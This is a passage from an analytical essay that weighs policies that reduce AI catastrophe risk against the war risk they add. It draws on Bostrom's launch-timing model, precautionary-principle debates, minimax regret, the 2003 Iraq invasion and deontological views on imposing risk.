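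The war risk that a policy adds can also be a step risk or a state risk. An ultimatum adds a step risk because it creates a single crisis that ends one way or another. A moratorium has to be enforced for as long as it lasts, and each year may bring a new confrontation, so it adds a state risk. If the policy in the example added one point of war risk every year for ten years, instead of one point in all, the added risk would be about 9.6%. That would mean 191 million expected deaths, more than the 160 million prevented by removing two points of AI risk. The policy would have to end within about eight years to prevent more expected deaths than it causes.

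### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has since worked out when superintelligence should arrive to most benefit people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical causes, and a safe superintelligence might develop treatments that prevent most of those deaths.

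His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they might have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, and so live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

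A more useful model lets people wait while safety improves. Let *p₀* be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, and let safety research reduce that chance at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m₀* before a successful launch and *m₁* after it. The launch time that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)]

unless the formula gives a negative number, in which case people should launch at once. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 1/40 and *m₁* at 1/1,400. If the initial risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. If research cuts the risk by half each year, the best wait is only about four years, because the work is soon done. If it cuts the risk by just 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little.

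War hardly affects these results, because almost all the urgency in Bostrom's model comes from ageing and disease. A 0.5% yearly chance of a war that kills a quarter of humanity adds 0.125 percentage points to a yearly death rate of 2.5%. If a safe superintelligence would remove that extra danger, the 9.4-year wait shortens by about five months.

But the break-even rule leaves out those deaths. At 170,000 a day, they total 62 million a year. If the policy in the example also delayed a safe superintelligence that would have prevented nearly all of them, a delay of a little over two years would cancel the policy's net gain of 140 million lives. This is an extreme assumption, since treatments would take time to develop and reach people. The calculation also counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9. Still, a policymaker who cares only about people alive today can't ignore the deaths that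 delay would cause.

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival should wait much longer to launch. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs AI risk against the background risk of human extinction. The best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of success by no more than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving that year. If the background risk is *h* per year, safe AI would end it, and research cuts AI risk at a yearly rate *r*, then the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). With *h* at 0.05% and *r* at 10%, that threshold is just under 0.5%. At the same rate of research, the threshold in Bostrom's model is 19%, because it counts every individual death as part of the background risk.

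Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of AI catastrophe of a few percent. He also worried that selfish actors would accept greater risks than humanity should, and that spreading safety techniques might therefore lead them to launch AI sooner.

These results are consistent with Bostrom's earlier view. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the 2014 book, he judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He also recognised that concern for people alive today favours speed. The 2026 paper develops this second point and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

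In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future generally favours a longer wait before launching superintelligence, although it can favour a shorter one if life afterwards would be much better. Giving extra weight to the worst-off usually favours launching sooner, since the old and the sick can't wait as long. Safety research may also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

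Bostrom recommends no particular policy in the paper, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, some of which would increase the risk of war. A campaign for a pause could convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so make them compete harder. An international agreement could lead to conflict if members accused each other of cheating. An exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to armed forces. He prefers a pause by a developer that is already ahead, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. When he wrote, though, any lead was only a few months, which left little time to pause.

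In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion, *optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic expected people to use the calculation to support acceleration even though it sets aside almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people could be one part of a more complex moral view. That seems the right way to use the calculation. The paper shows that delay does great harm to people alive today, but it doesn't measure how much a real pause would change the risk of war.

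### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

Baum (2019) weighs nuclear risk against another global catastrophe in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, asking whether governments should prepare to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives. A deflection programme could prevent a collision that would devastate the Earth, but it could also give governments a reason to keep nuclear weapons or make their use seem more normal.

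Baum first works out how much nuclear explosives would add to other methods of deflecting asteroids. Governments could deflect many asteroids without them, so the explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent collisions. Such collisions would be terrible but are very rare, so the programme would remove only a small part of total asteroid risk.

The effect on war is harder to judge. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive but may also deter states from starting one, so it is unclear whether the risk rises or falls. The study reaches no firm conclusion. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, Baum writes that he expects nuclear deflection to increase risk overall but has low confidence in this judgement.

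As a rough check, Ord's figures support Baum's leaning. McAleese cites Ord's estimate that asteroids have about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is one in a thousand. Even if nuclear explosives eliminated the asteroid risk, they would cancel that benefit if they raised the risk from nuclear war by a thousandth of its current level, a change too small for anyone to measure. AI policy is different because the risk it could remove may be thousands of times larger than the asteroid risk, though estimates of AI risk are much less reliable.

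*Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, a later GCRI paper by Baum, shows how the answer could change over time. Keeping explosives for use against asteroids would conflict with disarmament only once the world had far fewer nuclear weapons than it does now. The paper also found that astronomers can lower both the asteroid risk and the war risk, without keeping any explosives ready, by warning armed forces about incoming asteroids. Armed forces might otherwise mistake an exploding asteroid for a nuclear attack. Baum lists seven past events that could have led to such a mistake, including a 2018 explosion above the Bering Sea that released as much energy as 173 kilotons of TNT.

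### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Maximising expected value can lead to alarming choices when one of the possible losses is vast. Suppose that extinction would prevent the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's calculation, and that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people but humanity would then recover. Expected value would favour a policy that made the war certain if it cut the probability of extinction by more than one in five million. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs a certain disaster.

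The problem is less severe here than it first looks, because the break-even ratio can't exceed 50 if 2% of such wars are existential. A policy that made war certain would then have to reduce extinction risk by at least two percentage points, about 100,000 times one in five million. This limit depends on the 2% figure, however. An advocate who claimed that humanity would recover from any war could still reach the original result.

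One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a government that did this could take a thousand separate decisions, each with a risk just below the threshold, and ignore a combined risk of nearly one in a thousand.

Another response is to value each additional life or year less than the one before. Bostrom includes a version of this, noting that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Applying his middle setting to his launch-or-never model makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, which lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. It would fall to 50% only for someone who thought 1,400 years were just twice as good as 40.

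Economists have a similar problem with extreme losses. Martin and Pindyck have to assume that the worst catastrophes are rare enough to keep the expected loss in their model finite, because the model can't rank policies if the expected loss is infinite.

Rejecting fanaticism altogether is also difficult. Given a choice between saving a million people for certain and a 99% chance of saving ten million, most people would probably take the gamble. They might also accept a further 1% cut in the probability to save ten times as many again. After a thousand such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 0.004%. Someone who prefers the original million has to identify the step at which the trade became a bad one, although each step looks much like the last.

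A policymaker can avoid much of the difficulty by checking whether a policy has positive expected value when only people alive today are counted. The policy that cuts AI risk by two points does, and neither of its probabilities is tiny. If a policy has positive expected value only when trillions of future people are counted, the case for it depends on untestable assumptions about the distant future, while the added risk of war is much easier to foresee.

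### Estimates made to fit the answer

Expected-value calculations can also be wrong because someone wanted a particular result. An official who favours striking a data centre need only claim that the strike would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by two percentage points instead of 0.2. Nobody could prove the claim false, since plausible estimates of a policy's benefit can differ 200-fold. An opponent can reverse the result just as easily by using a higher estimate of the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war.

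*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises the attitude among scientists that every interesting experiment must go ahead and that risk analysis exists to justify "this foregone conclusion". Governments are also tempted to use risk analysis to justify a conclusion chosen in advance when they have promised to be tough on a rival, or when an agency wants money for a new weapon.

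Honest estimates can mislead too. Suppose a government compares ten policies that all have a true net benefit of zero, and its estimates are typically off by 50 million lives in either direction. The best-looking policy will appear to save about 77 million lives on average, because it is the one with the largest favourable error. The problem gets worse when several governments can act independently. If five of them each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a strike passes the test, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so.

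Analysts can make these errors easier to catch by publishing the threshold as well as their estimate. In the example, the strike's supporters would have to show that it removes at least 0.25 points of AI risk for each point of war risk it adds. Critics could then ask what evidence supports 0.25 without agreeing on the exact figure. It would also help if people with no stake in the policy estimated both risks before learning which answer the government wants.

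## What does precaution advise when every option risks catastrophe?

An expected-value calculation is only as reliable as its probabilities, which for war and AI are mostly guesses. Many people who distrust such numbers prefer precaution, the idea that a government should act against a grave danger before anyone can prove it is real. Precaution developed in environmental policy, where unnecessary action mostly wastes money. But unnecessary action against a nuclear-armed rival could start a war, so a cautious government has to decide which catastrophe to guard against.

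Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread statement. They called for precautions even when the science of cause and effect is unsettled, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many other variants. The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted people to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently bad outcome.

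These versions don't help with a policy that raises the risk of war. The Rio wording removes the same excuse for ignoring AI as for ignoring war. Someone who follows Jonas will believe the gloomy forecasts about both. Peterson's rule rules out every option, because AI could kill billions if the government does nothing and a war could kill billions if it acts.

### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein (2003), a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that this problem is general. A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries some risk. He thinks people miss this because of "system neglect", which means they focus on the danger in front of them and overlook a regulation's other effects. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein 2005) lists war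 among the subjects on which the principle could leave a government without direction.

Defenders reply that he attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. Most wordings cover only severe dangers, and in past disputes over substances such as asbestos, the harms of regulating and of not regulating were far from equal. This reply works well for asbestos but is weaker here, because nuclear war is also a severe danger.

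Requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies does not help either. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's side effects meet the same standard of evidence. There is at least as much evidence that nuclear weapons can kill millions of people as there is that AI can.

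### Three repairs

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the contradiction by limiting when the precautionary principle applies. He starts with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is the sensible choice. But someone who always followed maximin would turn down excellent gambles to avoid trivial losses, so Gardiner adds conditions, mostly borrowed from John Rawls. The chooser must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have unacceptable worst outcomes, and the threats must be realistic.

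A threat to bomb a rival's data centre doesn't meet all of these conditions. The probabilities are unreliable and an AI catastrophe would be unacceptable, but the threat doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, since it could lead to nuclear war without stopping the AI. The government would also risk things it values greatly, including peace and the medical advances that a safe superintelligence might bring. So Gardiner's principle doesn't settle the matter. It would support a measure that sacrificed little and was sure to prevent the catastrophe, but Steel objects that almost any sensible rule would do the same.

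Steel's own solution is a requirement he calls consistency. A government can adjust how much evidence and how much harm should trigger a precaution, but the version of the principle it uses to justify the precaution must not also rule it out. He says the principle could not justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, if no version passed this test.

A government might adopt the precautionary rule "stop anything that could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity by 2050". This rules out the rival's AI project, but also the threat to bomb it, since the threat could lead to war. A narrower rule might be "stop anything with at least a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050". If the AI risk is 10% and the threat adds one percentage point of war risk, this rule prohibits only the AI project, so it can justify the threat. But if the government accepted the tournament superforecasters' estimate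 of 0.73% for AI catastrophe by 2050, no threshold would rule out the project without also ruling out the threat, because the threat would be more dangerous.

Consistency therefore gives an answer when one danger is clearly larger or better supported than the other. But it doesn't depend on whether the threat would work, so an ultimatum that no one obeyed could pass. Steel also requires efficiency, which means choosing whichever passing precaution involves the least harm and expense. That would favour sanctions or talks wherever they would protect people as well as bombing would.

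Despite his objection, Sunstein (2006) argued in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. People often underrate the expected value of enormous losses, and politicians put off measures that cost money now but bring benefits much later. Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as one example.

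Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applied this thinking to AI. He would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by guarding against it. He thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case is far worse and the losses from avoiding it are modest. In his view, strong protective measures against AI can be reasonable, but he warns that eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits, and that a precaution can create uncertain risks of its own.

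Whether precaution supports a policy that raises the risk of war depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today count, AI extinction is 1.6 times as bad as the severe nuclear war, which is too small a difference to call "far worse". If all future generations count and later centuries are safe, it is 49 times as bad, and Sunstein's principle gives real support to accepting some risk of war.

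He also thinks that complete ignorance of the odds is rare, and that a range is often enough. Suppose a policy adds at most one percentage point of war risk, for an expected loss of 20 million lives, and removes between 0.3 and 5 points of AI risk, for an expected saving of 24 million to 400 million lives. The government can accept the policy without a more precise estimate, because even the low end of the range exceeds the expected loss. If the policy might remove only 0.05 points, the low end falls to 4 million, and the range no longer shows whether the policy would save more lives than it costs.

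Sunstein's worry about using maximin too often also applies to war. He imagines a society that spends so much on eliminating a few hazards of unknown probability that it has nothing left for likely ones. Similarly, a government that accepted one extra percentage point of war risk to stop each of ten frightening technologies would raise the total risk of war by nearly ten points.

### Maximin and minimax regret

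Some advocates of precaution prefer a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. A government that follows the rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, so it weighs missed benefits as well as disasters.

Suppose a government doesn't know whether advanced AI is dangerous or manageable and refuses to guess the odds. If AI is dangerous, enforcing a moratorium cuts the risk of AI catastrophe from 50% to 30%. If AI is manageable, enforcement cuts that risk from 1% to 0.5%. Either way, enforcement raises the risk of war by three percentage points. As in the earlier expected-value example, an AI catastrophe kills 8 billion people and a war kills 2 billion. If AI is dangerous, expected deaths under enforcement are therefore 0.30 × 8 billion + 0.03 × 2 billion, or 2,460 million. The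 table gives all the figures in millions. In its last scenario, enforcement drives AI projects into hiding and raises the risk of AI catastrophe from 50% to 55%.

| Scenario | Deaths if the government refrains | Deaths if it enforces | Regret for refraining | Regret for enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 4,000 | 2,460 | 1,540 | 0 |
| AI is manageable | 80 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| **Worst of these two** | **4,000** | **2,460** | **1,540** | **20** |
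| AI is dangerous and enforcement backfires | 4,000 | 4,460 | 0 | 460 |
| **Worst of all three** | **4,000** | **4,460** | **1,540** | **460** |

Strict maximin can't separate the two options, because AI could still kill everyone after enforcement. The table instead compares expected deaths in each scenario, a method known as Γ-maximin. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) groups Γ-maximin with maximin and minimax regret as conservative choice rules.

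With only the first two scenarios, minimax regret and maximin both favour enforcement. Wrongly refraining leads to 1,540 million more expected deaths than enforcing would, while wrongly enforcing leads to 20 million more than refraining would. Each further point of war risk from enforcement adds 20 million expected deaths, so minimax regret favours refraining once enforcement adds more than 41 points. Maximin favours enforcement up to 80 points. If enforcement cuts the risk of AI catastrophe in the dangerous case by only two points, from 50% to 48%, these limits drop to 5 points for minimax regret and 8 for maximin.

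If enforcement could backfire, the two rules give different advice. Maximin now recommends refraining, because enforcement has the worse worst case. Minimax regret still recommends enforcement, and would do so unless backfiring could add more than 18.5 points of AI risk. Even without a backfire, maximin recommends refraining if enforcement might achieve nothing when AI is dangerous, because the worst case of enforcement is then 4,060 million deaths, slightly above the 4,000 million from refraining. A follower of maximin who takes seriously titotal's view that ultimatums fail would therefore never issue one.

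The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found a similar split in an example about a dying lake. A chemical might save the lake, but it would harm animals that drink there. The worst case is that the chemical harms the animals and the lake dies anyway, so maximin means leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret means adding the chemical, because people would regret the lake's preventable death more than a wasted treatment. Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary rule of the two, since precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

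Both rules depend on which scenarios the government includes. According to Jeroen Hopster, everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to warrant precaution. This requirement excludes fantasies, but an enforcement campaign that fails or backfires is a realistic possibility.

Minimax regret also involves a hidden guess about the odds, so a government can't use it to avoid guessing. With two options and two scenarios, it always gives the same answer as assuming each scenario has a 50% chance. Sunstein calls that assumption arbitrary, since people who know nothing about the odds have no more reason to think them equal than unequal.

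### Options that hold up under many assumptions

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making, which starts with the policies instead of the probabilities of different futures. Analysts test each policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them and disastrously in few. They then identify what the failures have in common, so that people who disagree about the future can still agree on when a policy would be a mistake.

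A small version of this analysis uses six guesses at how many points of AI risk enforcement removes (−5, 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20) and five at how many points of war risk it adds (0.5, 1, 3, 10 and 30). With the same death tolls, enforcement reduces expected deaths in 17 of the 30 combinations. In the other 13, it falls below the earlier break-even threshold of a quarter of a point of AI risk removed for each point of war risk added. In the worst combination, it adds a billion expected deaths.

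Suppose that negotiated inspections, with no threat of force, would remove half as much AI risk as enforcement and add a tenth as much war risk. Suppose also that they would remove no AI risk where enforcement would fail or backfire. Inspections then save lives in 20 of the 30 combinations and never lose more than 60 million. But where enforcement works best, saving 1,590 million lives, inspections save only about half as many. Someone convinced that AI is very dangerous and that threats work would therefore prefer enforcement.

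An analyst could change the count of 17 out of 30 by testing different guesses, so it isn't a probability. The method also can't find a robust option where none exists. It is most useful for finding out what a policy's supporters have to believe.

Governments can also make a policy more robust by delaying the parts they can't undo. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein suggests that regulators who can't yet judge an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A government might pay now for a system that tracks AI chips, so that it could stop large training runs if evidence of danger grew. But some options, such as hacking into a rival's power grid in advance, themselves risk starting a war.

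### Iraq, 2003

In November 2001, American officials briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind thought the same attitude lay behind the invasion of Iraq.

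The doctrine of treating a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty goes much further than expected value. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, which could justify costly action. A government that treated the attack as certain would act as though it expected 500,000 deaths, and could accept a response a hundred times as deadly as expected value would justify. The doctrine also contradicts itself when applied consistently, because the government would have to treat a 1% chance that its response led to catastrophe as certain too.

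Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar, and Wiener, who helped develop the risk-risk framework, argue that the invasion of Iraq was the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. President Bush argued in 2002 that waiting for a threat to develop fully would mean acting too late, much as environmentalists argued about pollution. But the political sides switched positions on precaution between the two issues. Bush cited scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act on climate change, while Germany's foreign minister, a Green, demanded firm findings before anyone attacked Iraq.

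American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no weapons of mass destruction. One reason analysts had overestimated Iraq's weapons was that they had so often underestimated weapons programmes before. Stern and Wiener cite a list of 11 cases between 1949 and 2003 in which a programme proved more advanced than intelligence agencies had believed. After failing to prevent the attacks of September 2001, the agencies were determined not to miss another threat. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress could overcorrect in the same way.

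The government also gave too little thought to what the war itself might do. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, predicted in February 2003 that the fighting would last six days to six months. By June 2005 he said that the insurgency might last up to 12 years. One group of economists who favoured the war on cost-benefit grounds had expected it to cause about 35,000 deaths over 30 years, but a later study counted about 32,000 in the first two to three years. Stern and Wiener write that the planners also neglected the risks that the invasion could help terrorists recruit, tie down troops needed elsewhere, encourage other states to strike first and make allies doubt the next warning. The fear about recruitment proved justified, since the Islamic State, which captured Mosul in 2014, grew out of the al-Qaeda branch that formed in Iraq after the invasion.

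Some of this was foreseeable. *Preemption in Iraq*, published before the war by CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, described the case for attacking as strong but warned of significant risks, including an unclear effect on terrorism.

Stern and Wiener's most important point is that the invasion could have been a mistake even if Iraq had had the weapons. War would have given Iraqi officials or looters a chance to pass them to terrorists, and that danger would have been greatest if the government's claims were true. About 380 tons of high explosives did disappear from a site that inspectors had warned the Americans to guard. Conversely, even a small chance that Iraq had the weapons could have justified a war that was cheap and safe enough. Stern and Wiener accept that a careful analysis beforehand might have supported invading, but they doubt that anyone did one. For AI, it follows that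 neither proof of the danger nor uncertainty about it would be enough to settle whether bombing a data centre was justified.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so attacking it was less dangerous than attacking a nuclear power would be. But the feared attack was also far smaller than human extinction, so failing to act would have done less harm. The case is better evidence of how frightened officials treat side effects than of whether they should fear AI.

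Stern and Wiener want experts outside the responsible agencies to review preventive attacks beforehand, as the White House already reviewed environmental rules. Supporters of quick action object that a review could cause a fatal delay. Stern and Wiener answer that analysts can study likely scenarios in advance and update their work in a crisis. The invasion of Iraq took months to prepare, which left plenty of time for a review. A government might have only days to stop a training run, but studying scenarios in advance works there too.

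### Who has to prove what?

One side of the AI debate wants developers to prove that their systems are safe, while the other wants anyone who would risk a war over AI to prove that the danger from AI is real.

Developers profit from their systems and know the most about them. If they must show that a system is safe before they proceed, they have a reason to look for its dangers. Under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise", they may prefer not to know. Proof here requires meeting a set standard of evidence, not certainty. If a superintelligence did escape control, evidence gathered afterwards would come too late.

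One reason to put the burden of proof on the government that threatens force is that innocence can be impossible to prove. American officials said in 2002 and 2003 that the burden lay with Saddam Hussein. If he had handed over some weapons, they would have suspected him of hiding more, and when he said he had none, they accused him of stonewalling. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, complained that Washington had treated "unaccounted for" as meaning "existing". Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran. A Chinese laboratory might likewise refuse American inspectors because it feared spying, even if its models were harmless.

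The figures in the table suggest how strong the evidence should be. If *R₁* is the regret for enforcing wrongly and *R₂* the regret for refraining wrongly, enforcement saves lives in expectation when the chance that AI is dangerous exceeds

*R₁* / (*R₁* + *R₂*)

If enforcement adds three points of war risk, the probability that the danger is real must be at least 20/1,560, or about 1.3%, to justify it, so fairly weak evidence of danger would be enough. If it adds 30 points, the required probability is about 36%. If it adds three points but removes only two points of AI risk in the dangerous case, the required probability is about 17%. Supporters of a less effective policy need to be more certain that the danger is real.

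The burden of proof can also fall on different parties for different decisions. It seems reasonable to make a company prove that its model is safe, because if the regulator is wrong to require this, the delay to a useful product can lead to deaths but doesn't start a war. A government that wants to bomb another country's data centre should have to show that the project is dangerous, that the strike would make a catastrophe less likely, and that the added risk of war is small enough. Supporters of enforcement can fairly answer that conclusive evidence about the AI may not arrive in time. That is a reason to accept weaker evidence of the danger, but the government should still have to show the other two points, which concern its own plan.

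## May a government put people at risk of nuclear war to protect them from AI?

Even if a government showed that a rival's AI project was dangerous and that bombing it would save lives on balance, some people would still say it had no right to order the attack. Deontologists ask who would cause each harm and whether the people put in danger could fairly complain. In the earlier example, a policy cuts the risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% and adds one percentage point to the risk of war, saving 160 million expected lives and losing 20 million. A deontologist might reject the policy because the government would help cause the war deaths, whereas without the policy it would only fail to prevent deaths from AI. Most of the people the policy endangered would also never have agreed to the risk.

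### Causing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. Someone is walking on the only road and can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must not run her over, even though the five will drown. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, use this case to explain that deontologists usually believe reasons against causing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm or reasons to provide an equal benefit. The comparison with benefits matters here because the driver would be rescuing five people as well as killing one.

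A simple way to apply this to policy is to count each death that the government causes as *k* deaths that it allows. The policy then passes when

Δ*a* × *A* > *k* × Δ*w* × *W*

In the example, 160 million must exceed 20 million times *k*, so the policy passes if *k* is below 8. If the policy removed only 0.3 percentage points of AI risk, it would save 24 million expected lives and fail for any *k* above 1.2. Many people would refuse to run someone over even to save eight others, but a driver who did so would be certain to kill a particular person, while the government would be adding a little to the risk that many people face.

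The government may also be helping to cause the AI risk, not just allowing it, if its own companies are building equally dangerous systems with its contracts and permits. It could hardly claim to be protecting human life if it bombed a data centre in China while a similar one kept running in Texas.

Governments have a duty to protect people as well as not to harm them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life in human rights law requires states to take precautions against AI that could cause human extinction, and that no scientific, medical or military aim could justify that outcome. This is a strong argument for regulating laboratories at home but a weaker one for using force abroad, because the people who would die in a war also have a right to life.

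### A right not to be put at risk

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't fire. The stranger is unharmed and never finds out. Smith argues in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the player has still infringed the stranger's rights. No amount of fun could justify the act, and a bystander could use even extreme force to stop it.

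This helps the case for attacking a dangerous AI project. If a laboratory is risking everyone's lives, other people need not wait for the harm to occur before stopping it. But a strike that risks nuclear war also endangers people who have done nothing wrong, just as a bystander would if he stopped the roulette player by setting fire to a crowded building.

The simplest explanation of what is wrong with Russian roulette is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to any risk of harm. That right would rule out the strike, but it would also rule out making toast, since a toaster could start a fire that kills a neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody could drive either, because every resident of a town could veto it.

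Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a risk has to be before it stops violating anyone's rights. He saw no natural cut-off, because on the usual view of rights, stealing even a penny violates them. Smith describes two problems with choosing a threshold anyway. One is that imposing even a very small risk can seem clearly wrong, as when someone plays Russian roulette on a stranger with a six-chamber revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The stranger's risk of being shot is one in 600,000.

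An example by the philosopher David McCarthy shows the other problem with a threshold. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, giving a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. But dumping it in the river is worse, because there is about a 63% chance that someone comes to harm. A threshold would lead to the same mistake about war. A policy that added a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of a war killing 2 billion people would give the average person only a one-in-40,000 chance of dying from it, but that amounts to 200,000 expected deaths.

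McCarthy holds that people have a right not to be put at any risk, but that others may infringe it for a good enough reason, as a dying man may take medicine that belongs to someone else. Critics reply that if wanting toast is a good enough reason, the right gives little protection. McCarthy also takes up Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that roulette is worse than toast because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith answers that a player is hardly any better if he has no wish to endanger anyone but pulls the trigger because he was promised a slice of toast. By the same reasoning, a government that bombed a nuclear power's data centre couldn't excuse itself by saying that it never wanted a nuclear war.

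Smith's own solution is to judge a risk by how abnormal the harm would be, not how improbable. If a toaster kills a neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as a fault in the wiring. If the one loaded revolver fires, nothing has gone wrong with it, and the stranger was just unlucky. On this test, a strike on a nuclear-armed state imposes a serious risk even if the odds of retaliation are low, because retaliation would need no special explanation. But a laboratory that trains a system it doesn't know how to control might also be imposing a serious risk, since losing control of it would hardly need a special explanation either.

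### Consent and fair exchange

People in Ghana or Brazil could starve in a nuclear winter, but unlike voters in the country that orders the strike, they have no say in who governs it. They have not agreed to the AI projects either. If every person's actual consent were necessary, it would be wrong both to run an AI project and to attack one.

Sven Ove Hansson proposes a way to avoid giving everyone a veto over actions that put them at risk. He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that others may override this right when the risk is part of a fair system of exchange that benefits the person exposed to it. Neighbours, for example, accept the danger from each other's cars.

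A farmer in Ghana would get something in return for the risk of war if the AI could have killed everyone, but much less if the main danger was that China would overtake the United States. Either way, the exchange is unequal, because the US government decides how much risk she bears and she can't decide how much it bears. Hansson's view therefore fits a treaty that gives neutral countries a vote on enforcement much better than it fits an ultimatum from one great power to another.

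### Judging by each person's prospects

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to each person individually. A contractualist compares the strongest complaint any one person has against each option and doesn't add complaints together. On this view, sparing millions of people a headache could never justify letting one person die.

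The philosopher Johann Frick extended this to risk by judging each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the view with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. With the second vaccine, about a thousand children will die. Frick would still choose it because it gives every child better prospects. He would not choose a vaccine that was certain to fail for a thousand children whom doctors could identify in advance.

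The same test applies to a policy that risks war. Suppose that 1.9 billion people live in the countries that would fight and 6.1 billion live elsewhere. A war that kills 90% of the first group and 5% of the second would cause about 2 billion deaths. A policy that raises the risk of war by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of dying by 0.9 points for people in the warring countries and 0.05 points for others. If the policy also reduces the risk of extinction from AI by more than 0.9 points, everyone is more likely to survive. The two-point reduction in the example is well above that threshold.

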